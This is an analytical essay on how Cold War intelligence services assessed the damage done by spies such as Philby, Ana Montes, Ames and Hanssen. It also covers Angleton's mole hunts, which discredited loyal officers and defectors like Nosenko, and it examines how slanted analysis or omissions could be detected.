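MI5 received proof of Philby's spying in 1962. In January 1963 MI6 sent an officer, by most accounts Philby's old friend Nicholas Elliott, to confront him in Beirut. On 11 January Philby arrived "sober and cheerful" with a typed statement and apologised for not having finished it. He promised to hand over the rest that evening, in a lavatory during dinner. Reuters' *Secret UK Files Detailing Confessions of Cambridge Five Spies Released* (2025) describes the surviving confession as six pages long and incomplete.

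Philby's written confession covers 1932 to 1940. He joined MI6 in 1940, so the service learned almost nothing from it about his work as one of its own officers. In conversation he claimed to have spied from 1934 until 1946, and he admitted in passing that he had told the Russians about Volkov. He gave no meaningful explanation of why he had stopped. The Independent reports that the end date was false and that he had never stopped working for Moscow.

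The choice of 1946 suited Philby because it covered the Volkov case, which already pointed to him, but excluded everything he had learned in Washington. An assessor who believed him would have cleared the part of his career that mattered most to the Americans. Soon after giving that date, Philby slipped away on a Russian ship, so nobody could test it in months of debriefing, as American officials later did with Ames and Hanssen.

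### Albania and the American secrets

From 1949, Britain and the United States secretly sent Albanian exiles home to start an uprising against the Communist government, which killed or captured many of them. Philby helped coordinate the operation from Washington, and many writers have blamed him for its failure. He very probably warned Moscow. But the CIA was still parachuting men into Albania in 1953, two years after he had left Washington, and the government kept catching them, partly by forcing a captured radio operator to call for more. The exiles also kept secrets badly. To measure how much of the harm Philby caused, an assessor would have to establish what he knew about each group before it left and whether the government could have learned it from someone else.

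Philby's conversations with American colleagues are even harder to reconstruct. He lunched regularly with James Angleton, a CIA officer whose later search for moles also did harm. Investigators might trace a document that Philby handed over through a list of missing papers or a Soviet file, but they would have no record of what Angleton said over lunch unless one of the two men had written it down.

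Neither Britain nor the United States has published a full assessment of Philby's work, and it is unclear whether either ever made one. The MI5 files contain interrogations, bugged telephone calls and surveillance reports, which a service collects to catch a spy. Any review of the judgements he wrote for MI6 would more naturally be in MI6's own archives, which remain closed. Coldspur's *Special Bulletin*, a critical blog post on the 2025 release, asks who at MI5 today could explain the whole Philby affair.

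The government also had political reasons not to investigate Philby's influence. The Independent reports that Prime Minister Harold Macmillan was dismayed when MI5 caught John Vassall, an Admiralty clerk who spied for the Soviet Union. Macmillan foresaw a row in the press and the possible fall of his government, and said it was better to discover a spy and control him "but never catch him". A full account of Philby's influence would have embarrassed ministers far more than Vassall did.

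### Montes becomes the Pentagon's Cuba expert

Much more is public about Montes, mainly because of the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). The office's staff went through more than 250,000 pages of documents and more than 40 transcripts of her debriefings, and interviewed Montes and 78 current and former officials.

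Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes in late 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department and a graduate student angry about American policy in Nicaragua. She joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in September 1985 and worked on Central America until February 1993, when she took over analysis of Cuba. The FBI wanted to watch her for longer, but arrested her on 21 September 2001 because the DIA was about to give her work connected with the war in Afghanistan.

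Montes never carried classified papers out of the building. She memorised what she read and wrote it down afterwards for her Cuban handlers. Because she believed the DIA could monitor her computer, she searched only for subjects she could explain as part of her job. An access log, which had been so useful against Hanssen, would therefore have shown only searches that fitted her work as a Cuba analyst.

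Montes's official work gave her several ways to influence what the government believed. She briefed members of Congress and represented the DIA at meetings between agencies. After Cuban fighter jets shot down an exile group's two aircraft in February 1996, she spent about two weeks at the Pentagon as its Cuba specialist. She also helped write the national directives that told American human intelligence officers what to find out about Cuba. An analyst who leaves a question out of such a directive can keep evidence from being collected, and honest colleagues will then correctly report that they have none.

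Montes's colleagues admired her. The head of the CIA, on behalf of all the intelligence agencies, gave her a certificate praising her for strengthening "a collegial strategy among analysts" who worked on Cuba. In November 2000 the National Intelligence Council accepted her for a research fellowship. By then investigators suspected her, and the DIA stopped the move by freezing all such transfers.

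### What the reviewers looked for

In April 2002 the head of the CIA ordered a damage assessment of the case, and the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive finished it in January 2005. Its terms of reference focused on identifying the classified and sensitive information that Montes had put at risk. The inspector general's description of them does not mention bias in her analysis.

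Montes produced hundreds of reports in her years at the DIA. A senior DIA official told The Washington Times (2003) that reviewers were checking "every product she was involved in authoring" for signs of slant. Montes told her debriefers that she had not slanted any.

Montes's denial is weak evidence by itself. She also insisted that the Cubans had played no part in her decision to apply to the DIA, although her own lawyer had told prosecutors during the plea negotiations that they had directed her there and helped with the application. Her description of her working habits to the inspector general's staff is more useful. She said she had tried very hard not to say or write anything that the available intelligence did not support, in order to avoid suspicion. This makes sense, because Havana needed her to keep her job to go on supplying secrets, and she might have lost it if she had written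 a run of visibly biased papers.

The released text of the inspector general's review mainly concerns security and the search for the spy, and it contains no finding on whether Montes slanted her analysis. The damage assessment remains classified. The most authoritative public statement came from Michelle Van Cleave, who had overseen that assessment, at the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' hearing *Cuba's Global Network of Terrorism, Intelligence, and Warfare* (2012). She said that Montes had been able to influence estimates about Cuba "in her conversations with colleagues".

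Van Cleave had read the evidence, so her statement deserves weight, but she gave no example and did not say how large the influence was. She also said that it came through conversation. If Van Cleave was right, reviewers could have checked every line Montes wrote and still missed much of what Montes did. The inspector general's staff could not recover all the old letters, notes and records of meetings, and senior officials had trouble remembering what had happened years earlier.

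### The dispute over the 1998 report

Most of the public argument concerns a single paper, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *The Cuban Threat to U.S. National Security* (1998), which Congress had required by law. Its main conclusion was that the loss of Soviet support had turned Cuba's armed forces into a "stay-at-home force" with minimal ability to fight a conventional war.

Critics see a spy's influence in this. RealClearWorld's *Underestimating Cuba's Espionage Threat* (2008) says that Montes produced a large part of the paper, and Americas Quarterly's *The Spies Nobody Knows* calls it "discredited". At least some of their suspicion predated her arrest. The Washington Times reported that agency officials had for years described the DIA's work on Cuba as biased towards portraying Havana as harmless.

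Brian Latell, formerly the CIA's leading analyst of Latin America, has given more specific examples. In 1989 Cuba convicted several senior officers of drug trafficking. Montes accepted that this was the real reason for the trials, while Latell thought Fidel Castro was purging his rivals. Latell also wrote that in 1993 she argued, against the evidence available at the time, that the Cuban military wanted closer relations with the United States.

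The earlier example is weak. Montes was still working on Central America in 1989, so her opinion of the trials can't have had much influence on official estimates of Cuba. The men could also have been both traffickers and rivals. The claim about 1993 is more serious because she had just taken over the Cuba account and Latell says the evidence was against her, but it is still one expert's account of a disagreement with another.

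*“True Believer” Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, published by the Lexington Institute, is a sceptical review of a book by Scott Carmichael, the DIA investigator who pursued Montes. The reviewer, Philip Peters, a Cuba analyst who had known her, thought Carmichael offered only conjecture on whether she had skewed her analysis. He noted that the government had not revised the 1998 paper after her arrest, although a more alarming one would have suited the Bush administration. In 2005 the intelligence agencies also softened their view of Cuban biological weapons, agreeing unanimously that it was "unclear" whether Cuba had ever had an offensive programme.

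This test is reasonable, since removing a biased analyst should change the conclusions, but it is imperfect. The government may have left the 1998 paper unchanged because it was busy with Iraq, and the remaining analysts had learned the subject partly from Montes and her files. The judgement on biological weapons is better evidence because the agencies made a new assessment more than three years after she left, when an administration hostile to Castro would have welcomed the opposite conclusion.

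Other agencies also worked on the 1998 paper, including the CIA, the National Security Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau, according to Defense Secretary William Cohen's letter to Congress (Department of Defense, *Text of Transmittal Letter*, 1998). Their agreement counts for less if they took their views from Montes in meetings. But the inspector general's staff found that analysts outside the Pentagon thought less of her than her own agency did, and some colleagues considered her emotional and unyielding about Latin America. People with that opinion of her are unlikely to have copied her conclusions without thinking.

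Montes probably had a modest effect on the paper's tone and on some of its closer judgements, but its main conclusion did not depend on her. It was well known in 1998 that Cuba had lost the Soviet money that paid for its army, and nothing that has emerged since her arrest has shown that the army was stronger than the DIA believed.

### How honest analysts could have been misled

Montes could also have distorted American estimates without writing anything biased. The DIA official told The Washington Times that her position let her tell Havana what the United States knew about the Cuban military and, perhaps more important, what it did not know. According to *CubaBrief*, published by the Center for Free Cuba, a group opposed to the Cuban government, Van Cleave told Congress that Montes had "compromised all Cuban-focused collection programs" used to eavesdrop on senior Cubans.

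If Montes had told Cuba which radio links the Americans were intercepting, the Cubans could have hidden a new unit by keeping all mention of it off those links. An honest analyst would then have found no sign of the unit and written that it probably did not exist. Montes could have written the same thing, and it would have been a fair summary of the evidence. A reviewer who compared her papers with the intercepts would have found no bias, even though her spying had made the intercepts misleading.

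### Telling slant from honest opinion

Montes told her debriefers that she believed Cuba was not an enemy of the United States or even a threat to it. When she described Cuba as weak and defensive, she may have been giving her sincere opinion as well as serving Havana. A reviewer therefore cannot rely on the usual test for a lie, which is whether the speaker believed what she said, and has to ask whether the evidence supported her conclusion.

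Analysts with no loyalty to the enemy also misread evidence. Graves recalls that Israeli intelligence had several warnings before Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973. Its analysts discounted them because they were convinced that Egypt would not fight until it had air superiority and that Syria would not fight alone. If an Egyptian spy had written those assessments, reviewers would have found the kind of errors they expected from a spy.

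Montes's colleagues had faced a similar difficulty in 1996. On 23 February of that year, American officials attended a meeting Montes had arranged with representatives of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group that had recently organised a visit to Cuba. The next day Cuba shot down the exiles' aircraft, and a representative of the group soon told the press that Washington shared the blame. One of Montes's colleagues suspected that Cuban intelligence had planned all this to influence American opinion and that she had helped. A DIA investigator interviewed her and others who knew about the meeting. Their accounts supported hers, and he could not substantiate the suspicion. Her later arrest makes it more plausible, but arranging such meetings was a normal part of her job, and the timing may still have been a coincidence.

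Counting Montes's judgements would help only if reviewers had a great many of them. An honest analyst might settle close questions in the milder direction half the time, and a slanting one 60 percent of the time. If reviewers found that she chose the milder answer to 12 of 20 close questions, they would learn very little, because an honest analyst would choose at least that many about one time in four. If she chose it for 60 of 100, chance would be a poor explanation, because an honest analyst would reach that total only about 3 percent of the time. Reviewers could then say that she leaned one way, but not that she did it for Havana, since an honest analyst who thought Cuba was weak would lean the same way.

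### Why an omission is harder to find than a false fact

Other evidence can expose a false statement. If an analyst writes that a Cuban airfield is empty, a photograph taken that day may show 20 aircraft on it. Omissions are harder to catch this way, because a paper that leaves things out can still be accurate in every sentence.

Suppose an analyst has ten reports on whether Cuba is developing a certain weapon. Five are each twice as likely to appear if Cuba is developing it, and the other five are each twice as likely to appear if it isn't. If she starts at even odds and uses all ten, the odds stay even. If she leaves out three of the first five, the remaining seven give odds of 8 to 1 against, and her readers will think there is only an 11 percent chance that Cuba is developing the weapon. A reviewer who checks her sources will find that all seven reports are genuine and that she described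 each one correctly.

To catch her, the reviewer has to find the three missing reports and show that she had read them. An access log would serve a different purpose here than in Hanssen's case. It would show what Montes had read when she wrote a paper, and the reviewer could compare that with what she included. He would then have to rule out innocent reasons for the omissions. Analysts leave out most of what they read because their readers are busy, and one of the missing reports may have come from a source everybody distrusted.

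A spy's influence on emphasis is harder still to prove. By Peters's account, the 1998 paper called Cuba's military capability "residual" and the threat "negligible", which are judgements of degree that a photograph cannot disprove. Cohen seems to have wanted a different emphasis, which he could express without disputing any fact in the paper. In the Department of Defense's *Secretary Cohen Forwards Cuban Threat Assessment to Congress* (1998), he accepted that the conventional threat had declined but said that he remained concerned about Cuba as a base for spying on the United States.

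An analyst can also slant her work by demanding more proof for one conclusion than for the other. Montes's rule of writing only what she could support was good practice if she applied it to everything. If she required three sources before calling Cuba dangerous but only one before calling it harmless, her work was biased even though she appeared cautious. A reviewer can test for this by comparing the evidence behind her alarming statements with that behind her reassuring ones.

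Any such review is weakened by the reviewers' knowledge that Ana Montes was a spy. They will suspect Cuban influence when they read "negligible" in one of her papers, but might overlook the same word in a colleague's. A fairer test would be to mix her papers with other analysts' papers on Cuba from the same years, remove the names, and ask experts who had seen none of them to mark the ones that went beyond the evidence. If they marked hers no more often than the rest, that would be some evidence that she had not slanted her papers, though she could still have influenced the colleagues whose papers were used for comparison. Nobody has said publicly whether the DIA tried such a test.

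Meanwhile, people went on using the 1998 paper. Americas Quarterly complained that Kathy Castor, a member of Congress, had quoted it in a letter urging President Barack Obama to take Cuba off the list of state sponsors of terrorism. The DIA could issue a fabrication notice against a defector who had invented his story, but it had no such grounds for recalling the paper, because nobody had publicly identified a false statement in it. It could have asked analysts who had never worked with Montes to redo the assessment from the original reports. That would have been more useful to Castor and her opponents than a verdict on Montes's motives.

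## Mole hunts that discredited honest officers and true information

A service that has been deceived can also make the opposite mistake and reject true information. James Angleton, who ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974, believed that the KGB had moles in the CIA and had sent virtually every important Soviet defector and volunteer who came to the West. Later CIA reviews found that he had misjudged several of the most valuable Soviet sources, and by then his suspicions had ended or stalled the careers of loyal officers.

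### Why Angleton expected deception

Angleton had seen large-scale deception work. He served in London during the Second World War, when Britain caught virtually all the German agents in the country and used many of them to mislead Berlin. British codebreakers could read the agents' radio traffic with Germany, which helped their colleagues manage the deception. In *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"*, an article in a CIA journal, Royden (2011) traces Angleton's later views partly to this success. Angleton also studied the Trust, a supposed anti-Bolshevik organisation that the Soviet secret police controlled in the 1920s. Most of the regime's opponents rallied to it before the police arrested its leaders. Communist Poland used a resistance group in the same way until 1952, while Britain and the United States were supporting the group.

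Philby visited the CIA 113 times while he was in Washington, and 22 of those visits included meetings with Angleton, who either took no notes or destroyed them. As late as 1956, Angleton thought Philby might not be a mole. Royden considers it almost certain that Philby's flight in 1963 made Angleton more willing to believe that the CIA had traitors too, although no record of Angleton's reaction survives.

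### Golitsyn's changing claims

Anatoliy Golitsyn, a mid-level KGB officer, defected in Helsinki in December 1961. He told the CIA that he knew of one Soviet spy in its ranks, code-named "Sasha", who had worked in Germany. He ruled out any Soviet agent "as high as a country desk". By October 1964 he was naming five CIA employees as moles and saying there could well be 30.

According to Royden, Golitsyn based nearly all the new accusations on his general knowledge of KGB methods and on CIA files, which Angleton had arranged for him to read. Only the lead to Sasha came from what he had learned in the KGB.

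Golitsyn also changed his opinions about Soviet policy. In August 1962 he said the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China was real. One of his questioners then wondered whether it might be an elaborate deception, and Golitsyn soon insisted that it was. This claim deserves very little weight because he made it only after his questioner had suggested it. He later said that the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 were deceptions too.

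Golitsyn also warned that the KGB would soon send a false defector to discredit his information. When another KGB officer defected in 1964, Angleton took him for the false defector, so Golitsyn remained the staff's main authority on the KGB. Cleveland Cram, a retired CIA officer, describes these events in the Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Of Moles and Molehunters* (1993).

### Nosenko's defection, confinement and clearance

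The new defector was Yuri Nosenko, a KGB captain who had first approached the Americans in Geneva in June 1962, while he was the security officer for a Soviet disarmament delegation. He wanted about $250 in Swiss francs to replace missing money, and in return he gave the CIA a lead to John Vassall, the Soviet spy in the British Admiralty. According to one CIA cable, he had "conclusively proved" he was genuine. Angleton showed Nosenko's information to Golitsyn, who suggested that the KGB had sent Nosenko to divert attention from Golitsyn's own leads.

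Nosenko defected in January 1964, two months after the assassination of President Kennedy. He said he had been responsible for the KGB's handling of Lee Harvey Oswald, the accused assassin, who had lived in the Soviet Union, and that the KGB had never recruited Oswald. His account was reassuring if true, but if the KGB had sent him, it might have been hiding a role in the assassination. Richard Helms, then in charge of the CIA's secret operations, later said this was why he and the agency's head, John McCone, approved Nosenko's confinement.

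The CIA gave Nosenko his first polygraph test that April. The examiner had been told beforehand that Nosenko was a plant and that the test was meant to break his story. CIA officers then accused him of lying in every answer, although later reviewers found no sign of deception in several important ones. The CIA held him for more than three years, in almost total isolation from August 1965, while Golitsyn advised his interrogators. Nosenko never confessed to being a plant.

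In December 1965 Leonard McCoy, a reports officer in the Soviet division, wrote a 31-page defence of Nosenko. He argued that Nosenko had given the CIA uniquely valuable information about the KGB, while many of Golitsyn's leads were vague. David Murphy, the division's chief, rejected the paper, so in April 1967 McCoy wrote directly to Helms, who by then headed the CIA. That October the agency transferred Nosenko to its Office of Security, which ended his solitary confinement and questioned him again.

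The FBI and the Office of Security both cleared Nosenko in the autumn of 1968. Bruce Solie, who wrote the Office's report, credited him with information on some 2,000 KGB officers and 300 KGB agents or contacts. Angleton still disagreed, arguing in January 1969 that accepting Nosenko would mean repudiating Golitsyn, whom he called "a proven reliable KGB source".

After Angleton's dismissal, the CIA brought John Hart out of retirement to re-examine the case. In his report, *The Monster Plot* (1976), named after the mocking term for Angleton's theory, Hart criticised Nosenko's questioners for keeping faulty records, failing to interrogate him systematically and assuming deception from the start. According to Heuer's *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987), Nosenko's treatment had incensed Hart, who concluded that the doubts about Nosenko were "of our own making". Angleton and others who had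 worked on the case strongly disputed the findings, according to MuckRock's *James Angleton and the author of report that "debunked" his work*.

### The case against Nosenko

Tennent Bagley met Nosenko in Geneva in 1962 and later became deputy chief of the Soviet division. He argued for the rest of his life that Nosenko was a false defector, most fully in his 2007 book *Spy Wars*.

The doubters' most serious argument that Nosenko was a KGB plant began with Pyotr Popov, a GRU officer who spied for the CIA until the Soviets arrested him in 1959. The doubters believed that a mole in the CIA had betrayed Popov. Such a mole would also have told the KGB about Nosenko's 1962 meetings with the CIA, and the KGB would hardly have let Nosenko return to Geneva unless he was working for it. The reasoning is good if the mole existed, but the hunts never found one, and the Soviets could have caught Popov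 in some other way.

Nosenko had also lied about his rank and some smaller matters. Peter Deriabin, an earlier KGB defector who questioned him in person, was certain that the KGB had sent Nosenko. In his *Report to the Presidential Commission on CIA Activities Within the United States* (1975), Angleton pointed to the convenient timing of the Oswald story and added that the first polygraph test had not supported it. Hart represented the CIA when the House Select Committee on Assassinations discussed Nosenko in public in 1978, but the committee concluded the next year that Nosenko had lied about Oswald.

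These are reasonable grounds for doubting what Nosenko said about Oswald, but weaker grounds for thinking that the KGB sent him, because a defector may exaggerate his rank or knowledge to get a better welcome. Some of his supposed lies also turned out to be translators' mistakes. The harm he did to the KGB makes it more likely that he was genuine.

However, the internal studies that support this view are not neutral. Royden drew on a contribution from McCoy, Nosenko's main defender, and Cram had decided after several interviews with Angleton that he could no longer trust Angleton's judgement or truthfulness.

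### Why no evidence could refute the theory

Angleton could fit almost any evidence into his theory. He took a source's false reports as KGB deception and true ones as KGB bait. When Nosenko said that he knew of no mole in the CIA, Angleton concluded that the KGB had sent him to protect one. Golitsyn was the only KGB defector Angleton and his followers believed, because no other defector agreed with them. They regarded any Soviet volunteer who vouched for Nosenko as another plant.

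Britain had needed codebreakers to manage its deception of Germany, so Angleton reasoned that the KGB must have moles in the CIA to report whether its own deceptions were working. Failure to find a mole did not count against the theory, because it was taken to mean that investigators had not looked hard enough.

Angleton was right that accurate reports do little to clear a source. His mistake was never specifying what information the KGB would refuse to give away, so a source could not prove him wrong by providing it.

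Oleg Penkovsky, a GRU colonel, spied for Britain and the United States in 1961 and 1962. Cram notes that his first delivery included accurate lists of Soviet agents abroad. Suppose that, before seeing the lists, a CIA officer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the KGB controls Penkovsky. He judges that a genuine source in Penkovsky's position would have a 50 percent chance of delivering such lists, and that the KGB would sacrifice its own agents in only 2 percent of deceptions. The lists are then 25 times as likely to come from a genuine source as from a controlled one, and his estimate should fall from 80 percent to about 14 percent.

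The officer can avoid this result by saying that the plot is so important that the KGB would give up anything for it. He is then assuming that either kind of source would be equally likely to provide the list, so his estimate stays at 80 percent. He can say the same about every later list.

Such reasoning can also cast suspicion on the people who use it. Clare Petty, who worked on Angleton's staff and had accepted his theories, eventually concluded that Angleton was either a giant fraud or a KGB agent. There was no good evidence for this, but a real Soviet agent in Angleton's position might well have tried to make the CIA distrust its best sources.

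### Officers, sources and a spy who got away

Peter Karlow was the first officer to suffer. Golitsyn thought that Sasha's name began with "K" and ended in "ski". When the CIA showed him a list of employees with Slavic names, he picked out Klibanski, Karlow's birth name. This was weak evidence even if Golitsyn remembered correctly. If 20 innocent people had fitted the description as well as the spy did, each of the 21 would have had less than a 5 percent chance of being Sasha. The FBI investigated Karlow and concluded in 1963 that he was not Sasha. The CIA pressed him to resign anyway, reportedly at Angleton's urging.

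In November 1964 the CIA and the FBI began a joint mole hunt based on Golitsyn's accusations. The FBI left after three months because it no longer trusted him, but the CIA continued alone and reviewed the files of scores of its officers. Richard Kovich's career stalled although nobody found evidence against him. Congress later passed special acts to compensate Karlow and Kovich's family.

Murphy came under suspicion too, although he had supported the case against Nosenko. The FBI saw no reason to investigate him, and Angleton's own staff cleared him in 1970. Angleton continued to distrust him, and William Colby, who became head of the CIA in 1973, had to order another review. Royden thinks this finally convinced Colby to make Angleton retire, which he did in December 1974. The CIA's *Cunning Passages Contrived Corridors* gives more attention to the uproar at the time over the agency's operations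 inside the United States.

The harm to CIA operations against the Soviet Union is harder to measure. Veterans told Royden's sources that Angleton's suspicions had paralysed recruitment. An internal CIA study found that they had hindered the search for new sources and made officers doubt even information they could check. It did not measure the full loss because searching the case files would have taken too long.

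Suspicion of Soviet sources did not paralyse the CIA in every case. Angleton considered Dmitri Polyakov a plant from the start, yet the CIA ran him for years and found him one of its most productive Soviet sources. Doubts about Penkovsky became serious only after his arrest in October 1962, so they did not stop the CIA from using his missile manuals during the Cuban crisis. However, the agency did not complete the study that cleared him until 1979.

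Angleton also used the theory to dismiss true information about Soviet policy. Polyakov and two other Soviet sources had supported the view that Moscow and Beijing had fallen out, but in 1966 Angleton told his staff that the quarrel was staged and that the KGB was using all three men to make it believable. Three years later, Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting each other on their border.

The hunt also missed a real spy. In 1964 the CIA firmly identified Sasha as Igor Orlov, a contract agent who had stopped working for it in 1961. But according to Cram, Golitsyn had confused Orlov with an American military officer in Germany who was giving the KGB more valuable material, including CIA reports. Nosenko had supplied a lead pointing to the same officer. Because it came from Nosenko, Angleton's staff ignored it and never compared it with Golitsyn's. British investigators did not doubt Nosenko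 in 1962, and his information helped them identify Vassall quickly after a long search based on Golitsyn's lead.

Leslie James Bennett, a civilian counterintelligence officer in the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, also came under suspicion, partly because of Petty's speculation. Angleton suggested that the Canadians consult Golitsyn, who had stayed at Bennett's home a year earlier. Golitsyn declared Bennett a mole. The police forced Bennett out in 1972, although he had passed his polygraph tests. The force did have a Soviet spy, but he was almost certainly Gilles Brunet, a sergeant who died in 1984 without facing charges. The Canadian government cleared Bennett in 1993 and paid him $140,000.

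### The British suspicions of Roger Hollis

British mole hunters had better reasons for suspicion than Angleton did. Philby had just fled when Golitsyn spent nearly five months in Britain in 1963. In 1964, the art historian Anthony Blunt confessed to spying for Moscow while working for MI5 during the war. Arthur Martin and Peter Wright, two MI5 officers impressed by Golitsyn, thought someone senior was still protecting Soviet operations. They suspected Graham Mitchell, MI5's deputy head, and then Roger Hollis, its head until 1965.

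The evidence against both men was circumstantial. A committee that looked for Soviet agents in MI5 and MI6 found none, although several MI6 officers had to resign for unexplained reasons. Lord Trend, a former Cabinet Secretary, later reviewed the case against Hollis and agreed with MI5 that nobody could prove he had been a spy. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, told Parliament in 1981 that the official reviews had found no evidence to support the charges. Wright was not persuaded and published his accusations in *Spycatcher* in 1987.

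Trend's conclusion that guilt had not been proved left room for doubt. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had secretly worked for Britain since 1974, provided better evidence after his escape from Moscow in 1985. He had researched the question while in the KGB and said that neither Hollis nor Mitchell had worked for it. Some senior KGB officers had suspected that the public row over Hollis was a British intelligence operation.

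Michal Goleniewski, a Polish intelligence officer who defected in 1961, had another reason for thinking that Hollis was innocent. MI5 had used Goleniewski's information to catch several Soviet agents, and he thought that a KGB mole at the head of MI5 would have made sure they escaped. The KGB might have sacrificed those agents to protect Hollis, but there is no sign that it did.

### The innocent man pursued in Hanssen's place

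The FBI had been sceptical of Golitsyn, yet in the 1990s it spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer for Robert Hanssen's crimes. The search for the mole was biased from the start towards suspecting the CIA. In March 1993 a joint unit listed 40 CIA employees with access to the Soviet operations lost in 1985 and 1986, but it made no similar list for the FBI. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that, in its search for the mole who turned out to be Hanssen, the FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees, although it had information suggesting that the mole might be one of them.

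The inspector general considered it understandable that investigators first suspected the CIA officer. He sometimes behaved in ways that looked suspicious, and investigators believed an objective, scientific process had led them to him. But when an extensive investigation produced no conclusive evidence that he was a spy, the squad became surer of his guilt. Several senior FBI managers had serious doubts but generally deferred to the investigators.

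The FBI then sent the Justice Department a 70-page report and asked whether it could prosecute him. The report presented him as the most damaging spy since Ames. It did not mention the doubts of the managers, some of whom expected prosecutors to turn the case down for lack of evidence. Prosecutors were still reviewing the report in 2000 when the FBI identified Hanssen.

Hanssen discovered the investigation in the FBI's computer system in the spring of 1999 and learned the suspect's name within a day. He said he decided to warn the Russians to "save" the man. If that was true, the pursuit of an innocent officer helped bring the real mole back to spying, although Hanssen also badly needed money. The FBI later exonerated the CIA officer.

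### Whether neglect after Angleton helped Ames

Angleton's defenders could argue that too little suspicion also does harm. In a 1975 report, Angleton warned that the CIA had cut its counterintelligence staff almost in half since 1973 and that many leads to possible moles were not being pursued. Ames began spying ten years later. After Ames was arrested, Woolsey answered critics partly by pointing to Angleton, whose hunts had discredited the search for traitors.

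Both explanations are probably partly true. A larger and more respected counterintelligence staff might have pursued the losses of 1985 and 1986 harder. The CIA was also careless about Ames in simpler ways. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, a supervisor in Mexico City had recommended counselling for his drinking, but nobody told the managers who were about to give him his counterintelligence post.

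Angleton's record gives little reason to think he would have caught Ames. While his staff was investigating innocent officers, it missed Larry Wu-Tai Chin, a translator who had been spying for China since before he joined the CIA in 1952. It also missed Karl Koecher, a Czech agent whom the CIA hired as a translator in 1973. In his report, Angleton takes credit for exposing Soviet spies in the early 1960s, but some of the best-known exposures of those years came from Goleniewski, whom Angleton never accepted as genuine.

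Royden proposes giving counterintelligence officers a say in operations but not the power to overrule everyone else, and rotating their senior managers so that one manager's theory can't dominate for 20 years. He would also bar defectors from seeing anything in a service's files beyond what they had reported themselves. That rule would have kept Golitsyn from seeing the personnel records he used to choose his suspects.

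## How long the assessments took and what they left unsettled

The Ames assessment took almost 20 months from Woolsey's order to the report for Congress, and the Montes assessment took 33 months. Ames had spied for nearly nine years before the FBI arrested him, and Montes for about 17. In the table, a dash marks a date that the official accounts do not give.

| Case | First loss or suspicion | Exposure | Assessment begins | Assessment ends | Later reviews and disclosures |
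|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philby | Volkov's capture, 1945; suspicion of Philby, 1951 | Proof, 1962; confession and flight, January 1963 | — | — | MI5 files opened, January 2025 |
| Cuba's false agents | — | Aspillaga's defection, June 1987 | — | — | Cuban television documentary, 1987 |
| Ames | Losses from 1985 | Arrest, 21 February 1994 | 10 March 1994 | Draft planned for 1 May 1995; report presented 31 October 1995 | Public detail, December 1995; State and Defense studies, reported January 1997 |
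| Hanssen | Betrayal of Polyakov, 1979–81; FBI learns of losses, late 1986 | Arrest, 18 February 2001 | — (under way by May 2002) | — | Webster commission, 2002; inspector general, 2003; follow-up, 2007 |
| Montes | A colleague's suspicion, 1996 | Arrest, 21 September 2001 | April 2002 | January 2005 | Defense Department inspector general, 2005 |

For someone relying on a false report, the delay that matters is the time between reading it and being warned about it. A Pentagon official who read a controlled source's report early in 1986 would have waited almost ten years for a warning. Haver's team worked for less than two of those years, so even a much faster team would have shortened the wait only a little. Most of the delay came earlier, while the CIA and the FBI knew they were losing sources but did not know why.

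### The years before the arrests

Missing records delayed the FBI from the start. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, the FBI's task force on the loss of Motorin and Martynov could not establish who had known about the two men, but still reported in September 1987 that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

Another FBI team spent two years reviewing old allegations of Soviet spies in the Bureau in chronological order. By late 1988 it had covered only leads from the 1950s and 1960s, and had concluded from them that two spies had worked in the FBI before 1964. The FBI abandoned the project in the summer of 1989, before the team had reached the losses of 1985. Starting with the newest losses would have been wiser, since whoever had caused them might still be spying, as Hanssen was.

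A separate study examined more than 50 FBI operations that had gone wrong since 1986. Its November 1988 report suggested that a spy in the CIA was the more likely explanation. In fact, Hanssen had betrayed most of the important operations the report discussed.

Secrecy between offices caused further delay. The FBI learned during the task force's work that the CIA had suffered similar losses, but the two agencies did not form a joint unit to study them until 1991. A book cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Gates Says Aides Failed to Tell Him About Ames* says that by September 1992 the CIA's mole hunters had concluded that Ames was probably a spy, but the CIA had not yet formally told the FBI. Gates, who was head of the CIA at the time, said that nobody had told him either, which supported his argument that he should not be blamed for what his subordinates had hidden from him. The joint unit's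 report of March 1993 only listed Ames among 40 CIA employees, although the unit had compelling evidence against him.

Congress did not know about the losses either. Combest (1995), in *Aldrich Ames Spy Case*, said the CIA had admitted breaking the law by not reporting them to the intelligence committees. Five members of the House committee had asked about espionage at the CIA while the agency was investigating. The committee found no evidence that any head of the CIA had decided to conceal the losses. Apparently none of the lower-level officers investigating them had thought to tell Congress.

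Some of this secrecy was sensible. The more people know about a mole hunt, the more likely the mole is to hear of it, as Hanssen did. But the secrecy also kept investigators from seeing all the evidence together, so one who knew only about the FBI's losses had little chance of noticing which of them a CIA officer could not have caused.

### What slowed the work after the arrests

Once the FBI had arrested a suspect, the prosecution came first. In the Ames case this caused a delay of only about nine weeks, because he pleaded guilty so soon. The plea let the assessors question him sooner but left the public with less information, since the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had expected a trial to provide the most complete record of what he had done. Hanssen pleaded guilty nearly five months after his arrest. Montes pleaded guilty in March 2002, six months after her arrest, and the order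 for a damage assessment followed in April.

The current American rules would allow similar delays. Directive 732 from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence requires that an assessment not "unduly interfere" with a criminal investigation or prosecution, and it sets no deadline for finishing the assessment.

Haver's team fell somewhat behind its own timetable. Beals reports in *CIA Investigator Predicts More Ames Fallout* that Hitz, the CIA's inspector general, told an audience at Harvard in March 1995 that the assessment would appear in five to six months. It appeared after a little over seven. The discovery of the missing warnings probably caused some of the delay, because Deutch asked Hitz that summer for a special report on them. The military's comments on the draft may account for more.

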